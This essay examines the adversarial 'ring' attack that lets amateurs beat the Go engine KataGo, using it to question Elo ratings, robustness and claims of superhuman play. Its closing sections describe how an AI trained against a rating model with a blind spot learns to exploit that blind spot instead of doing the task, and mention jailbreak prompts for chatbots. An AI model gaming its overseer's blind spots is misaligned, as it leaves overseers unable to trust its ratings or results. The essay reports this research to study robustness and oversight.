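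In Go, at least, an engine can beat every professional and still make errors that an amateur can predict. This contradicts the claim, made in reply to a critic in the discussion under Arbital's article, that an AI that isn't efficient at chess must not be able to play superhuman chess.

Another reader there offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. If people could predict its errors, it could also predict those errors and would correct them. The proof assumes that a very capable agent is also better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. KataGo is better than people at nearly every part of Go, but not at detecting when it has misjudged a ring of stones.

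Efficiency is relative to an observer, so an engine can lose it without changing. In 2021 nobody was predicting that KataGo would lose its rings, but by 2023 anyone who had read about the attack could predict it. An observer following Arbital's rule in 2021 who saw a ring running out of liberties would have assumed that KataGo had a hidden defense. Kasparov made the same assumption about Deep Blue's exposed king when he resigned a drawn position.

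Deferring to the engine remains sound in most positions. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare. According to Wu, top professionals produce a notable case only once every few years. A professional who dislikes KataGo's move in a quiet opening therefore has no more reason to object than before the attack. But if there is a large ring on the board, the player should count its liberties and trust that count over KataGo's judgment.

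### Is KataGo superhuman?

In the February 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the poster's main reason was that strong amateurs could now beat the best engines. Pelrine's rank is about sixth dan, which the poster compares to an International Master in chess.

The poster had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors firmly grasped basic concepts such as liberties and live groups. That would be a safe inference about a human player, since nobody reaches professional strength without learning to count liberties. An engine's skill at the difficult parts of the game turned out to be much weaker evidence that it had mastered the basics.

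One reader called the title misleading, arguing that a program had found the strategy after a great deal of training and people had only carried it out. The poster compared this to ordinary preparation. Suppose you studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of an opening he liked, and beat him with it. Most people would say you had won, not the computer, and they would say the same if a friend or a book had supplied the refutation.

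The reader replied that if you found Carlsen's weakness by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful whether you had beaten him. The poster answered that you would still have to condense the computer's findings into something you could remember and apply to new positions, as chess players already do. The poster would deny you credit only for a trick that needed no skill, such as two opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke.

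The poster has the stronger argument about Pelrine's games. Pelrine had no help during play and had to build a ring in a different position each time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that a human attacker doesn't need the network's weights or its move probabilities. The program needed access to KataGo's network to find the fault, but Pelrine could exploit the fault without it. The reader is right about the discovery, though, because without the program Pelrine would presumably have lost like everyone else.

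The same reader suspected that only KataGo had the flaw, since the attacking program rarely beat other engines. Tony Wang replied that even its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo was far too high for a program that he, who calls himself a weak amateur, can beat. A player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245, enough for the world's top 250, and ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human. The reader withdrew the objection.

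Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much help an attacker needs by the least compute that will train a program to beat the engine in a given share of games. Winning half the games can't require more compute than training the engine did, since an equally good copy would win half. An attacker who can download the engine needs no compute for training. Winning half the games is therefore no sign of a fault, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call it an attack if someone had only trained a stronger engine with less compute. They wanted a program that beat KataGo but lost to players KataGo beats.

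Some of the people who work most closely with the engines have changed how they describe them. Adam Gleave, who led the later work on defenses, told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team had started to write "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* quotes Stuart Russell, another of the researchers behind the attack, as telling the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

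Gleave's and Wu's wording is the most useful because it separates the fact that KataGo would beat Shin Jin-seo at ordinary Go without a handicap from the fact that Pelrine can beat KataGo with rings of stones. Nobody in the dispute denies either fact.

### Average and worst-case strength

A player's average strength depends on which opponents are counted. KataGo could, for example, win 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only one in fifteen against people who know the ring attack, as it did against Pelrine.

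| Share of opponents who know the attack | KataGo's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.6% |
| half | 53% |
| all | 7% |

An engine's rating depends on which opponents it has played. If one opponent in a thousand knows the attack, it will barely lower KataGo's rating.

Worst-case strength is the engine's win rate against the opponent that does best against it. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but every successful attack sets an upper limit. The original attack program won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting was at most 3%. By this measure KataGo was almost as exploitable as a player can be, whereas a perfect player would win at least half its games against anyone if both sides took each color equally often.

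Perfection is a harsh standard that no human meets either, so Tseng and colleagues suggest one they call human robustness. In their thought experiment, an all-knowing observer watches the engine play and may, at chosen moments, ask a person of ordinary skill to make the decision instead. The engine is human-robust if the person could never consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the engine would have got alone.

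The observer has to choose the moments because the person would otherwise need to know in advance where the engine goes wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. This can protect them by removing the group that the attacker needs, but they lose that protection as soon as they learn to play better.

None of the engines that Tseng and colleagues tested is human-robust, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could defeat the attacks virtually every time. But this test favors the human, because the observer looks for the engine's worst moments and never for the person's. The poster on LessWrong doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. The poster is probably right, but no one has tested a human player the way KataGo was tested, by training a program for thousands of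 GPU-days against a frozen copy of the player.

### When results don't fit on one scale

The attacking program wins nearly all its games against KataGo. Yet if KataGo beats a professional in 99 games out of 100, and the professional beats the program just as often, the Elo formula makes KataGo a 9,801 to 1 favorite over the program.

Mathematicians call results non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that many games combine such cycles with ordinary differences in strength. They picture the possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top. Height represents strength, so players higher up generally beat those lower down, and width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among players at the same height. The spinning top is widest in the middle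 and narrows towards perfect play, where there are fewer different ways to play well.

Records of human games are consistent with this. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper about an engine for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports that such circles were most common at middle ratings and rarer towards the top and bottom.

On this theory KataGo should be near the narrow tip, where a weak player has little chance of beating a stronger one. Wang and his colleagues present their result as a surprise for that reason. The theory and the result may be compatible, because records of human games contain only people who were trying to play well against everyone. The attacking program was trained to beat a single opponent, and no ordinary collection of games would include a player like it. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its lead over humans suggests.

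### Can one number describe skill?

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a satirical dialogue about a club player, Mr. Humman, who believes he belongs to a "top tier" in which nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Another character, Tessa, tells him that those odds would require a rating of 2330, only 70 points below the visitor's. He loses badly and attributes the loss to luck.

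Humman objects that a single number can't capture a chess player, since one player is better at forks and another at pawn structures. Tessa agrees that nobody has a number inside their head. She asks him to imagine every position that might arise between two players, each marked with an arrow showing whose move would be better and by how much. If 90% of the arrows point the same way, a single number will predict the results well, despite the exceptions.

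She also grants that other masters might see the visitor's weaknesses, but this doesn't mean that Humman could see or use them. Arbital makes the same point about efficiency. She leaves out the possibility, raised by the Go attack, that someone else could find the weakness and explain it to the weaker player.

A reply published three days later, apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, continues the dialogue with a more capable opponent for Tessa. Its main objection is that comparing players position by position misses their skill at getting to the right positions, since a move also affects which positions come up next. Elite players will choose an opening that loses 30 centipawns by an engine's evaluation if they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it, and in fast games they may give up half a pawn for complications that they handle better. A theoretically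 lost position can even be a better practical choice than a won one, if the win depends on a long line in which it is easy to go wrong.

The ring attack is an extreme case of this. KataGo beats Pelrine in nearly all lines of play, and he wins by steering the game into the few where it doesn't.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue showed that two players can differ in strength even if both play perfectly. The example assumes that chess is a draw with best play and compares two programs that never throw away a win or a draw. One always picks the moves that people find hardest to answer. The other offers a draw whenever the position is level, including on the first move. Nobody can beat either program, but the first would beat almost everyone, while the second would draw with any beginner who accepted its offer.

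Apriiori concedes that Elo ratings basically work most of the time. One rating each is enough to predict games between players who are far apart in strength and haven't prepared for each other. The ratings are less reliable when the players are closely matched or when one has studied the other.

### The prediction with its conditions

Vingean uncertainty therefore needs a more careful statement than "the stronger player will win". An observer who can't predict an engine's moves can still expect it to win if three conditions hold:

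- the observer knows what the engine is trying to achieve
- its opponent is like those it has already beaten
- the opponent has not searched for faults in it, or learned of one from somebody who has

Knowing the engine's goal matters because an observer can judge its skill correctly and still be wrong about what it is designed to achieve. Someone who expected AlphaGo to win by as many points as possible would have overestimated the margin in a game that it won easily by a few points.

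It is harder to judge whether an opponent is like earlier ones. Anyone who went by the attacking program's novice rank would have been almost certain that KataGo would win.

An observer can't tell from the engine's record whether the last condition holds, because KataGo's results looked equally impressive just before the attack. The observer has to ask who had a reason to look for faults, how long they looked, and whether they could practice on a copy of the engine.

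According to Arbital, we become more confident that a chess program will win as we become more confident of its power. A known fault weakens that connection. Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly their defended engines improved with longer search against the attacks and against copies of themselves with a fixed amount of search. The engines improved more slowly against the strongest attacks than against the copies. Extra search made them much better at Go in general but protected them less against an opponent who knew the fault.

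### What games made possible

People could discover all this because Go is unusually easy to check. The rules decide who won, so a captured ring proved KataGo wrong even when it had estimated its chance of winning at 99%. The researchers could also repeat the experiment easily. A fault that appears in one game out of a thousand has a 95% chance of showing up within about 3,000 games. A program can easily play that many, but no one could test a surgeon on that many operations. KataGo's training also gave it no incentive to mislead anyone, because it rewarded winning games and not persuading people that its evaluations were right.

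Writers who extend the case to more general AI mostly argue that the problem is worse there. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been a favorable case for robustness. Engines play it far better than people, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and learning to resist attacks doesn't conflict with learning to play well, as it can in other fields. They argue that if nobody can make an engine robust under those conditions, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that he saw little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots, such as prompts that trick them into giving harmful answers.

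This inference is plausible but uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. Self-play is a likely cause of the fault, and an AI trained on a wide variety of material may have different weaknesses. The computer scientist Huan Zhang warned against concluding from the attack that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. He thought the main lesson was that people do not fully understand the systems they build.

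In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) are most concerned about using one AI to supervise another. In many proposals for keeping AI aligned with people's goals, a helper system rates the main system's behavior, and training pushes the main system towards higher ratings. If the helper has a blind spot, the main system can score better by exploiting it than by doing the task. The attacking program learned in much the same way, with a frozen KataGo in place of the helper. In Go, the researchers noticed what was happening because the program's wins looked absurd to anyone who knew the game. When people can't judge a task themselves, the helper's rating might be the only result they see.

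A similar difficulty arises when an agent has to approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do, as in Vinge's principle. A long series of tests is the obvious substitute for that knowledge, but it can miss a flaw, just as years of self-play failed to expose KataGo's problem with rings of stones.

Yudkowsky uses chess to raise almost the opposite worry. In his dialogue, Tessa compares humanity facing a superintelligence to Humman facing the visiting master, who may well have weaknesses that Humman will never find. The Go attack let amateurs beat a far stronger player, but the program that found the fault needed an opponent that stayed the same through millions of training steps, learned nothing from its defeats and was always available for another game. People facing a superintelligence could not count on any of these conditions.
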